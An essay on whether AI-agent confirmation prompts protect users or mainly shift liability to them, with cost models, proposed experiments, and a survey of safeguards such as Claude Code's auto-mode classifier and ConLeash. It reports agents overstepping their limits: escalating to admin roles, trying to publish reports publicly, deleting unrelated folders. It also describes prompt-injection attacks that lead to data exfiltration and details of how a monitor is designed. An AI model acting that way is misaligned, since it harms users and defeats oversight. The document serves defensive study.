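Refunds work for card payments because the loss is a sum of money. If an agent buys a $400 ticket for the wrong day, a refund leaves the user almost as well off as before, apart from the time spent complaining and perhaps a more expensive ticket for the right day.

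Refunds cannot undo some of the harm an agent can cause, such as deleting the only copy of a family's photographs or sending a medical letter to a colleague by mistake. Compensation still matters to the injured person, and the prospect of paying it gives the provider a reason to prevent such accidents.

ChatGPT Wallet protects card numbers by using tokens that the card network can cancel and replace if they leak. A leaked diagnosis or private message can't be replaced, so preventing the leak matters more than deciding who pays for it. Providers therefore need to know how much confirmation prompts reduce such leaks.

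## How to measure protection and responsibility transfer separately

Total user losses can't show whether confirmation prompts protect users. If a user's losses rise after a provider adds prompts, the agent may have become more dangerous, or the provider may have stopped refunding people who clicked "approve". A simple model can separate these explanations.

### A model of who pays

Let H be the expected annual harm, in dollars, from an agent that never asks for approval. Let c be the catch rate, s₀ the user's share of losses without prompts, and s₁ the user's share with them.

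Without prompts, the user expects to lose s₀H. With prompts, total harm falls by cH, and the user expects to lose s₁(1 − c)H. The user therefore gains only if

s₁(1 − c) < s₀.

Suppose H is $20,000, and the user bears 20% of losses without prompts and 90% with them. These figures are invented, but the 13.6% catch rate comes from Anthropic's test.

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
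| Total harm | $20,000 | $17,280 |
| User pays | $4,000 | $15,552 |
| Provider pays | $16,000 | $1,728 |

The prompts prevent $2,720 of harm, but the user's expected loss nearly quadruples. At this catch rate, the prompts lower the user's expected loss only if s₁ is below 0.20 ÷ 0.864, or about 23%. If s₁ is 90%, the user would have to catch more than 78% of the harm for their expected loss to fall, which is above the overall catch rate in every agent experiment described earlier.

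The change in the user's loss has two parts:

s₁(1 − c)H − s₀H = (s₁ − s₀)(1 − c)H − s₀cH.

The approvals move $12,096 of the remaining loss onto the user. The harm they prevent would have cost the user only $544, because the provider would have paid for most of it.

This makes it possible to test whether prompts *mainly* shift responsibility, meaning that they move more loss onto users than they prevent for everyone. That is true when (s₁ − s₀)(1 − c) > c, where c is the share of harm that users catch, and s₀ and s₁ are the user's share of losses without and with approval. At a catch rate of 13.6%, approval would have to raise the user's share by more than about 16 percentage points. If users catch more than half the harm, the condition can't be met, because less than half is left to move. It also can't be met if the terms already make the user bear nearly every loss, however few dangerous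 actions the user catches.

Here, c must be a share of harm measured in dollars. Someone who refuses nine deletions that would each do $100 of damage and approves a tenth that does $10,000 has caught 90% of the dangerous actions but prevented only 8% of the harm. The model also holds H constant when prompts are added, although false reassurance could raise it.

### Adding time and mistaken refusals

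Prompts also cost the user time, T, and the value of useful work refused by mistake, F. The user then gains only if

s₁(1 − c)H + T + F < s₀H.

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, and refused about 6% of the actions they needed. Suppose the agent in the example produces 10,000 prompts a year, nearly all of them for safe actions. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour and each mistaken refusal costs $2 to fix, the prompts cost about $660 in time and $1,200 in refused work. They save $2,720, so the net saving is about $860. At $4 per mistaken refusal, the prompts would cost more than they save.

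Prompts can cost users more than they save them, even when approval shifts no responsibility. If users bear 20% of losses with or without a prompt, prompts save them $544 but cost them about $1,860. If they bear all losses either way, prompts save them $2,720, which is more than the cost.

### Five tests and how large they need to be

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

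n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The sizes below use this formula, or related ones for the countdown and vignette tests. The rates are assumptions.

| Test | Comparison | Outcome | Rough size of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded dangerous actions | Two prompt designs, each also tested on matched safe requests | Share of dangerous actions refused | 610 people, to tell 14% from 20% |
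| Random removal of prompts | The same recoverable actions with and without a prompt | Sessions with a harmful action, and the cost of repair | 740,000 sessions, if one in 1,000 goes wrong and prompts prevent 14% of these failures |
| Countdown or notice | A prompt, a countdown with a cancel button, a notice, or no signal | Share of seeded actions stopped | 1,600 people, to show that a countdown stops at most 3 points fewer than a prompt |
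| Coding of disputes | Similar losses with and without a recorded approval | Share of claims refunded | 385 claims, to tell 40% from 50% |
| Vignettes | The same accident with and without a click | Share of the loss that readers assign to the user | 390 readers, for a small difference |

### Seeded dangerous actions in real work

Anthropic's experiment, with one planted dangerous request per tester, is a good template. This design requires many testers, but planting many per tester would make such requests common and probably make people more alert than they normally are.

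A better version would test people on their own projects, several weeks after they agreed to occasional tests. The planted requests could copy real incidents. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped both. Unlike a command to erase a disk, requests like these test whether a user compares the action with the task.

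The main ethical problem is deception. A programmer who thinks an agent tried to leak a report may spend the afternoon looking for damage, so the software should reveal the test as soon as they answer. Employers shouldn't see individual results, or a failed test could be used to blame the employee for a later accident. Independent researchers may also have no ethics board to consult. Yan had none and ran the study without formal review, although it used only an imaginary traveler's accounts.

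Seeded tests can overstate protection because every seeded action triggers a confirmation prompt, unlike many real dangerous actions. Their results also depend heavily on how obvious the researcher makes the danger.

### Removing prompts at random

To measure harm directly, a provider could stop asking a randomly chosen group of users to confirm certain actions that the provider can reverse. It would then compare how often sessions went wrong, and what the repairs cost, between this group and users who still got the prompts. Unlike a seeded test, this would also count harm from agents that reach the same result another way after a user refuses an action. It would also provide the random assignment that Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions lacked.

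Serious mistakes are so rare that only a large provider could run this test. If prompts prevented half the failures instead of 14%, about 47,000 sessions per group would be enough. The provider could also run the test on riskier work. If one session in 50 went wrong, about 37,000 sessions per group would be enough to detect a 14% reduction.

Participants should agree in advance, and the provider should save a copy before each action, pay for repairs and stop the test if harm rises sharply. Because these precautions limit the test to recoverable actions, a finding that prompts prevent little harm wouldn't prove the same for irreversible ones. People may approve a file edit casually because they can undo it, but carefully read a request to delete a database.

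### Replacing approval with a countdown

A prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do, delays the action and requires an answer. Any of these three effects could protect the user. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the action runs unless the user cancels it. Comparing this with an ordinary prompt would show how much protection the required answer adds.

If the countdown stops as many dangerous actions as the prompt, requiring a click adds a record of the user's agreement but no protection. That would support the critics more strongly than a low catch rate would, because the provider could protect users equally well without collecting their approval.

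Researchers have to decide before the test how much two designs can differ and still count as equal. Yan found that users let most of the required work through under all three permission designs, but couldn't claim that the designs were equally good in this respect because the study hadn't set this margin.

The test should use only seeded or recoverable actions, since an unanswered countdown lets the action run. The results can also mislead if users leave the screen, because a prompt stays open until they return while a countdown runs out. Researchers should therefore report results separately for users who were present.

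### How refund decisions treat a recorded approval

Britain has a large set of bank transfer fraud disputes in which customers approved a payment, often after a warning, and later asked for their money back. Under a voluntary code that began in May 2019, a bank could refuse a refund if the customer had ignored an "effective warning".

*Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*, from the consumer group Which?, reported that banks were using this rule to shift responsibility to customers. One woman lost almost £33,000 after receiving a text message that appeared to come from Lloyds. The bank refused to refund her, partly because she had authorized the payments despite its warnings. She had noticed one warning, but the criminal on the phone talked her out of her concerns. The Lending Standards Board's *Review of Effective Warnings provision of the CRM Code*, which covered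 all nine firms in the scheme, found that some warnings never appeared and that firms used arbitrary thresholds for showing them.

Researchers coding such disputes need to record separately whether the customer approved, whether the firm used the approval as a defence, whether the decision-maker accepted that defence and how much money the customer got back. In one case, a man sent £10,000 to scammers posing as a savings bank. Starling Bank refused a refund because it had shown him two warnings, one of which he had to acknowledge. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British financial firms and their customers, ordered a full refund with interest because neither warning described the scam he faced. A study that treated every mention of an acknowledged warning as a transfer of responsibility would count one here, even though the customer got everything back.

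The record of an approval may be missing. *Authorised push payment to a fraudster impersonating the bank* describes a Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (CIFO) case in which a bank said its customer must have pressed a button to continue past a warning, but had no log to prove it. The ombudsman recommended a refund of £17,268, including interest, and the bank agreed. Firms also give several reasons for a single refusal. In a Financial Ombudsman Service case, Lloyds argued that a customer had ignored its warnings and had been dishonest about the purpose of the payment. Coders shouldn't attribute such a refusal to the approval alone.

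There is plenty of material to study. The Financial Ombudsman Service received about 20,000 complaints in 2025 from people who had authorized a payment as part of a scam, and the public can search its final decisions. Firms' private refund files would need more careful handling because they can include details of a customer's health or family troubles.

Published decisions can still be badly misleading, because they cover only people who pursued a complaint. According to Computer Weekly's *Finance ombudsman overturns more than three-quarters of bank decisions on APP fraud*, customers won over 75% of these cases. Suppose banks refuse 1,000 refunds, 100 customers complain and 75 win. Then 92.5% of refusals stand, but a study of complaints would put the figure at 25%.

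Users who clicked to confirm an action may be especially unlikely to complain about it. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied deceived customers who had signed a contract that contradicted the seller's promise. People tended to assume that even such a contract was binding, and telling them about consumer protection law only partly changed their minds. An agent's user might likewise assume that a confirmation is binding and give up, so researchers should start from a sample of losses, including those that led to no complaint.

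*The Contingent Reimbursement Model (CRM) Code*, from the Payment Systems Regulator, notes that mandatory reimbursement replaced the voluntary code on 7 October 2024, so refunds can be compared before and after that date. If customers who clicked past warnings now get refunds much more often, the voluntary code was probably letting warnings shift losses onto them. Scams and bank checks have also changed since then, so a careful study would include payments that the new rules don't cover, for comparison.

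### Experiments on blame after nominal approval

People may hold someone to an agreement even when they think it was unreasonable to expect that person to read it. In *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) told 100 people about Kevin, who activated a credit card without reading the contract and then faced a $5 fee for paying online. When the contract had two pages, 76% thought it reasonable to expect him to read it, compared with 34% when it had fifteen. Yet 86% agreed that he had consented to the fee with the two-page contract and 82% with the fifteen-page one, and the average blame scores were nearly the same (5.48 and 5.28 out of 7).

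In another experiment, people learned that a car owner hadn't read her warranty, which excluded vandalism. They were more likely to say she had consented to the exclusion if they also learned that someone had scratched her car, although her behavior was the same. Wilkinson-Ryan warns that disclosures can shift blame onto consumers even when they don't change what consumers do. An agent prompt that did this would transfer responsibility without protecting the user. But Kevin activated the card in both versions of his story, so that experiment doesn't show how much blame agreeing added.

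Working with an AI can also increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described harmful mistakes by a bank's lending team without saying which member had caused them. Across four studies, people held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, apparently because they thought the AI had less autonomy. They also held the human more responsible when they imagined themselves in that role. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to hack bank accounts for profit. When the second party only carried out the instruction, people blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave or received the instruction.

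Approving an AI's proposal can also make a person look more careful. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it when the AI recommended standard care (5.45 versus 4.74 out of 7), but about equally reasonable when it recommended nonstandard care. By analogy, people might not blame a user much for approving a command that looks routine. The analogy is loose because rejecting the AI's advice didn't prevent harm to the patient, whereas refusing a bad deletion saves the folder.

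People who confirm an agent's actions may feel less responsible than others think they are. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. When it got into trouble, they could choose from six, four, two or one of six possible actions, or reject them all. The last flight always ended in a crash. People offered a single action felt less responsible than the others, while having two, four or six made no reliable difference. They held the developer about as responsible as the others did, so they did not simply shift responsibility to the developer.

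An agent's prompt also offers one action to accept or reject. In the study by Faas and colleagues, rejecting everything couldn't rescue the drone, and participants did that in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice. Refusing a deletion prevents it, so an agent's user has a more meaningful choice, provided they can tell what they are deleting.

None of these experiments compared the same agent accident with and without an approval. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists keeping a human in the loop among the ways organizations shift liability to users and contractors, drawing on disasters such as the Uber crash and Chernobyl. Such cases can illustrate the pattern but can't show how much responsibility an approval click shifts.

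### A vignette for the approve button

A vignette experiment could isolate how the approval click affects who is held responsible. Every participant would read that an agent deleted a company's customer database, at a cost of $20,000. In one version, the user had let the agent work without asking. In the others, the user had approved "python3 reset_db.py", approved "permanently delete the live customer database", or let a countdown run out.

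Readers would then divide the $20,000 between the user and the provider. The difference between the versions with and without an approval estimates s₁ − s₀. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants instead ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. A ranking is easier to give, but it would stay the same if the user's share rose from 60% to 90%.

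Each reader should see only one version, as a juror would. Wilkinson-Ryan's participants blamed Kevin noticeably less when the contract was longer, but only if they compared both versions. Another group of readers could learn that testers approved 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. If this group assigned the user less responsibility than other readers did, evidence of how often people catch dangerous commands might help users in real disputes.

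Researchers could also test whether people blame a user for the click itself or would blame any human who was involved. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) used stories in which a driver or a car's software either failed to correct a fatal choice or overrode a safe one. In equivalent stories about an agent, one user would approve a harmful deletion and another would refuse a backup that would have saved the data.

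Ordinary readers can't show how a refund department or a judge would apply a contract, and a click may seem more important in a short story than in a long case file. Professionals would be better participants but are hard to recruit. Tacconelli and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,200 people to detect small effects in their four-version design, but ended up with 248 German physicians. The ethical risks are small, though participants should learn afterwards that a click doesn't always settle who pays.

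If the vignettes and the seeded tests use the same prompt screens, researchers can estimate both the catch rate and the extra blame placed on users for each design. A clearer prompt might well increase both, since users would stop more bad actions and look more careless when they missed one.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Test | Protection only | Transfer only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
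| Seeded dangerous actions | Users refuse these more often than safe requests | Users refuse both equally often | Users refuse these more often than safe requests | Users refuse both equally often |
| Random removal of prompts | Harm rises | Harm stays the same | Harm rises | Harm stays the same |
| Countdown or notice | The prompt stops more than no signal; a countdown may do as well | The prompt stops no more than no signal | The prompt stops more than no signal; a countdown may do as well | The prompt stops no more than no signal |
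| Coding of disputes | Approval doesn't affect refunds | Approval reduces refunds | Approval reduces refunds | Approval doesn't affect refunds |
| Vignettes | Readers assign the user the same share | Readers assign the user a larger share | Readers assign the user a larger share | Readers assign the user the same share |

Seeded actions measure only protection, so they can't distinguish prompts that only transfer responsibility from prompts that do neither. Refund decisions can detect the transfer, but not whether the prompts also protect. When prompts do both, the size of each effect matters. If users catch 30% of the harm and approval raises their share of the rest by 25 percentage points, the prompts prevent 30% of the total harm and move 17.5% of it (25% of the remaining 70%) onto users, so they would mainly protect.

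## What agent designers can use in place of, or alongside, prompts

A confirmation prompt reduces harm only when the user catches a problem. Other safeguards work even if nobody is paying attention. They keep the agent away from valuable files, make its mistakes reversible or block dangerous actions automatically, which leaves smaller losses for the user and the provider to dispute.

### Limits on access, and undo

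If an agent that sorts invoices can open only the invoice folder, malicious text can't make it delete family photos. A sandbox sets such limits on a computer, and narrow permissions do the same for online accounts. For example, the agent can be given a key that can read billing records but not change them.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues warn that users frustrated by such limits switch to Full Access, which removes them all.

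Limits on access can affect who is responsible, even though they don't record the user's agreement to any particular action. Cursor's terms, for instance, require users who let code run without review to provide suitable safeguards, so a badly configured sandbox could count against those users.

Undo lets users reverse an agent's mistake after it happens. If an agent moves a folder to a recycling bin for 30 days instead of erasing it, a mistaken deletion is much less serious. CAPER, described earlier, restores a snapshot when its reviewer rejects a command's effects. A provider can also hold an email for a minute before sending it. Undo doesn't help with leaks, but where it works, it hardly matters who approved the action. A provider that could cheaply have kept a copy but didn't may also have trouble defending its design in court.

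### How Claude Code's automated check decides

Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, doesn't cover most actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, which is a language model.

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it then reasons step by step about the same information. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted.

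| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

More than twenty default rules list actions to block, including mass deletions, disabling logs, running code from unfamiliar sources and deploying to production. The classifier then checks whether the user authorized the action. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as permission to make changes.

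Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the contents of any files or web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and hidden text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also loses useful context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

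In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In an unattended job, it stops instead, because nobody is there to ask.

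Users can keep prompts for particular actions. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that block an action or require confirmation apply before the classifier runs. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

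### The rollout, and an exception for production systems

Anthropic first released the check as a research preview for Team customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had pinned another default. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud companies still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On October 22, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

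Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, because a classifier doesn't eliminate risk. When its engineers introduced the classifier, they wrote that it was a substantial improvement for someone using bypass mode but arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic's test doesn't show how well people review changes they expect to be risky.

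*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who review their most sensitive work themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving technology company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but reviews the agent's messages to colleagues before they are sent. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they aren't a representative sample of users. Still, all three engineers focus their own review on actions they couldn't easily undo.

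### OpenAI's safeguards for dots

OpenAI combines several of these measures in dots. Each dot has its own computer, which keeps the dot's mistakes away from the files on the user's laptop but does little to protect connected accounts. A dot with full access to a mailbox could still delete messages, so the user's Custom Rules and the separate check before a dot acts matter most for those accounts.

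ChatGPT also lets users approve more than one action at a time without approving everything. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists an option to allow future low-risk actions on the same connected account, though riskier ones may still need confirmation. Members of company-managed workspaces can't choose "Always allow", and a saved approval doesn't override OpenAI's safety protections.

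Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested the check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by trying 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. With the check, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 19.03% without it, in Full Access mode, so the check stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against Claude Code, 0.09% succeeded without its check and none succeeded with it. Because the Claude models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, the test provides little evidence of how much Anthropic's check adds. OpenAI has since updated its check, and neither result shows how well the one for dots performs.

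### Approving a plan or a scope

Besides catching misunderstandings early, an approved plan records what the user wanted. If the user approved "delete the test folder" and the agent deletes the one next to it, the record helps the user show that the agent departed from the plan. But if the plan was only "clean up the project", the provider can argue that it covered almost any deletion.

Approving a scope means allowing a bounded class of actions. Ordinary allow rules are often poorly bounded because they specify a tool but not what the agent may do with it. A user who chooses "always allow" for a file-search tool while looking for prices has also allowed the agent to search their home directory for tax returns.

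ConLeash, a system presented by Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, draws the boundary around the action. It describes each request by four properties:

φ = (where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are, what the action does).

The user's earlier approvals define boundaries of the same form. A request runs without a prompt if it falls within one of these boundaries on all four properties. Otherwise, ConLeash prompts the user and offers a choice of scope, such as this file, this folder or the whole project. A user who allows reading in the sales folder won't see another prompt when the agent reads similar files there, but will see one if it tries to search the home directory or delete something.

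Users can also state absolute rules in plain language, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so compressing a forbidden file before emailing it doesn't bypass the rule. A language model translates each request into the four properties, and a fixed set of logical rules then makes the decision.

In a study with 16 participants, ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's requests run because earlier approvals covered them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. This increase is less worrying than it would normally be because ConLeash's lasting permissions were much narrower. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

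These results show that people will use narrower permissions when a product offers them. Whether those permissions prevent harm also depends on how people respond when the agent asks to exceed them, and they may approve those requests by reflex too. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash to the conventional prompts, but preference is weak evidence of protection, because Yan's participants felt in control even under a design that blocked much less overreach.

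Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real agent sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 requests went beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these, and Claude Code's check blocked six. This is limited evidence against Claude Code's check, because most steps outside an earlier boundary are probably harmless and Anthropic didn't design the check to catch them. But the check also let an agent delete a folder in a different project from the one the developer was working on. ConLeash would have asked the user first, though it would have shown five or six such prompts per session. It also took almost five seconds to translate each request, and the researchers hope to remove this delay by preparing translations in advance.

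Approving a scope shifts responsibility differently from approving a single action. One click may cover hundreds of actions the user never sees, which gives the provider a broad record of consent. A precise scope also protects the user, because they plainly didn't agree to anything the agent does outside it.

### Showing the combined effect of several steps

Neither a tool name nor a boundary reveals everything about a request. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, which would break the user's rule.

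The November 2026 paper's redesigned screen shows the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. A monitor produces that sentence by recording where each file's contents came from, based on the agent's actions and not its account of them. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the user still has to judge it.

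Participants refused more unsafe requests with this screen than with a full log, which listed the same facts in chronological order. After statistical adjustment, the screen's plausible effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more, so the layout may have made no difference. Most of the improvement over a conventional prompt came from showing people the evidence in either form. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, people did equally badly with both designs, approving 7 of 30 with each.

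The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small open models, this cut the attack runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Blocking reduced unauthorized actions much more than any approval screen did, although the tests used staged attacks and mostly assumed a complete record of the agent's actions.

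The paper suggests a sensible division of labor, in which the monitor blocks clear violations and a person decides cases where the monitor's evidence is incomplete. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A model estimates how likely an action is to exceed its scope or do damage, and fixed thresholds determine whether the action is allowed, blocked or sent to a person.

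### Who is responsible when nobody clicked

When an automated check replaces a prompt, the provider takes over a decision from the user, but the provider's terms may stay the same. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions", which would include actions that Anthropic's own check allowed. Kunsman accepts this, telling Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone arguably fits this arrangement better than prompts, because the user has less control but the same liability.

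Users may still be better off. The agent in the earlier model would do $20,000 of harm a year unsupervised. If the user bears every loss, they would lose $17,280 a year with prompts, at the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and $2,200 with a check that catches 89% of the harm.

The company that sets the check's strictness has the wrong incentives because it doesn't bear the losses when an overeager action gets through. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them overeager, Anthropic's figures imply that the first stage alone would miss 0.7 of the ten on average and block about 850 safe actions. Both stages together would miss 1.7 but block only 40 safe actions. Anthropic accepts one more missed overeager action to avoid about 810 mistaken blocks.

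That may well be the right choice. If each mistaken block costs the user ten cents in lost time, the 810 blocks cost $81, which is worth paying to save a database but not a scratch file. Users who meet too many blocks may also turn the check off. But a provider hears about every annoying block and, under these terms, pays for almost none of the damage from harmful actions the check misses. A loss guarantee like the one American Express has promised would give the provider a reason to weigh that damage against the annoyance.

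An automated check also changes the evidence in a dispute. The provider no longer has a click showing that the user knew about the action, and its logs may show that its software examined the action and allowed it. The provider can reply that the user could have switched to manual approval. That reply is fair if the user deliberately turned the check on, but weaker if they never changed the default.

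### Why users should keep a veto

In Anthropic's test, people caught only six dangerous commands that the check had allowed, so readers may reasonably ask why users should keep any say over individual actions.

One reason is that the check's mistakes are most often about what the user meant, and the user is the best authority on that. A person who can't read a shell script still knows whether "clean up the PR" was supposed to include overwriting shared history. Prompts that show a command mostly waste this knowledge, which a plain question about intentions would use.

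An attacker who finds a way past an automated check can use it against everyone who relies on that check. Users miss most attacks, but they don't all miss the same ones, and one user who refuses an action and complains can alert the provider.

A stop button, a short delay before sending, and a rule that forbids certain actions all let users veto an agent's actions without answering a prompt each time. A veto also lets people change their minds about safe actions.

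The main risk is that a provider will treat an unused veto as agreement. Someone who didn't press "stop" during a two-second deletion hasn't consented to it. If a veto is meant to protect users, the provider should state in its terms that failing to use it doesn't make them responsible for the loss.

Any remaining prompts should be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface are irreversible. Prompting only for those would mean 80 prompts per 10,000 actions, compared with 720 under manual approval in the Codex snapshot, though the comparison is rough because the two figures describe different kinds of work. Fewer prompts won't automatically make people careful, as Yan's second group showed, but making the remaining ones look distinct should help.

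### Sorting six actions

A designer can choose among these safeguards by asking whether anyone can undo the action, how much is at stake, and whether the user has relevant information that the system lacks.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Stakes | What only the user may know | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a project's tests in a sandbox | Yes | Low | Nothing important | Run without asking |
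| Delete a folder of old test data | Only if a copy exists | Unclear | Whether it holds the only copy of something | Move it to a recycling bin without asking |
| Email a colleague | No, after a short delay | Usually modest | Whether the message is accurate and tactful | Prompt with the recipient and full text |
| Buy a nonrefundable $400 ticket | Rarely | Moderate | The right date and acceptable price | Prompt with the date and price, plus a guarantee |
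| Upload a file of passwords to an unfamiliar address | No | High | Rarely anything | Block, and leave the user to do it by hand |
| Change the structure of a live customer database | Sometimes, with difficulty | Very high | Whether the backup works and who is using the system | Automated check, tested backup and personal review |

High stakes alone don't justify a prompt, as the folder and the passwords show. The user may know that the folder is irreplaceable, but a recoverable copy protects it even if they forget. With the passwords, a prompt would mostly give an attacker another chance to get them, since users seldom have a good reason to approve the upload.

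The database needs the most safeguards because each one can fail. The check may misread what the engineer authorized, the backup may be incomplete, and the engineer may approve a script without knowing what it changes. A report of the script's effects on a copy of the database would let the engineer judge those changes before approving it.

The same tool can belong in different rows. An email to 4,000 customers uses the same send command as an email to one colleague, but its stakes are closer to those of the database change. A product that sorts actions by tool name alone would treat the two emails alike.
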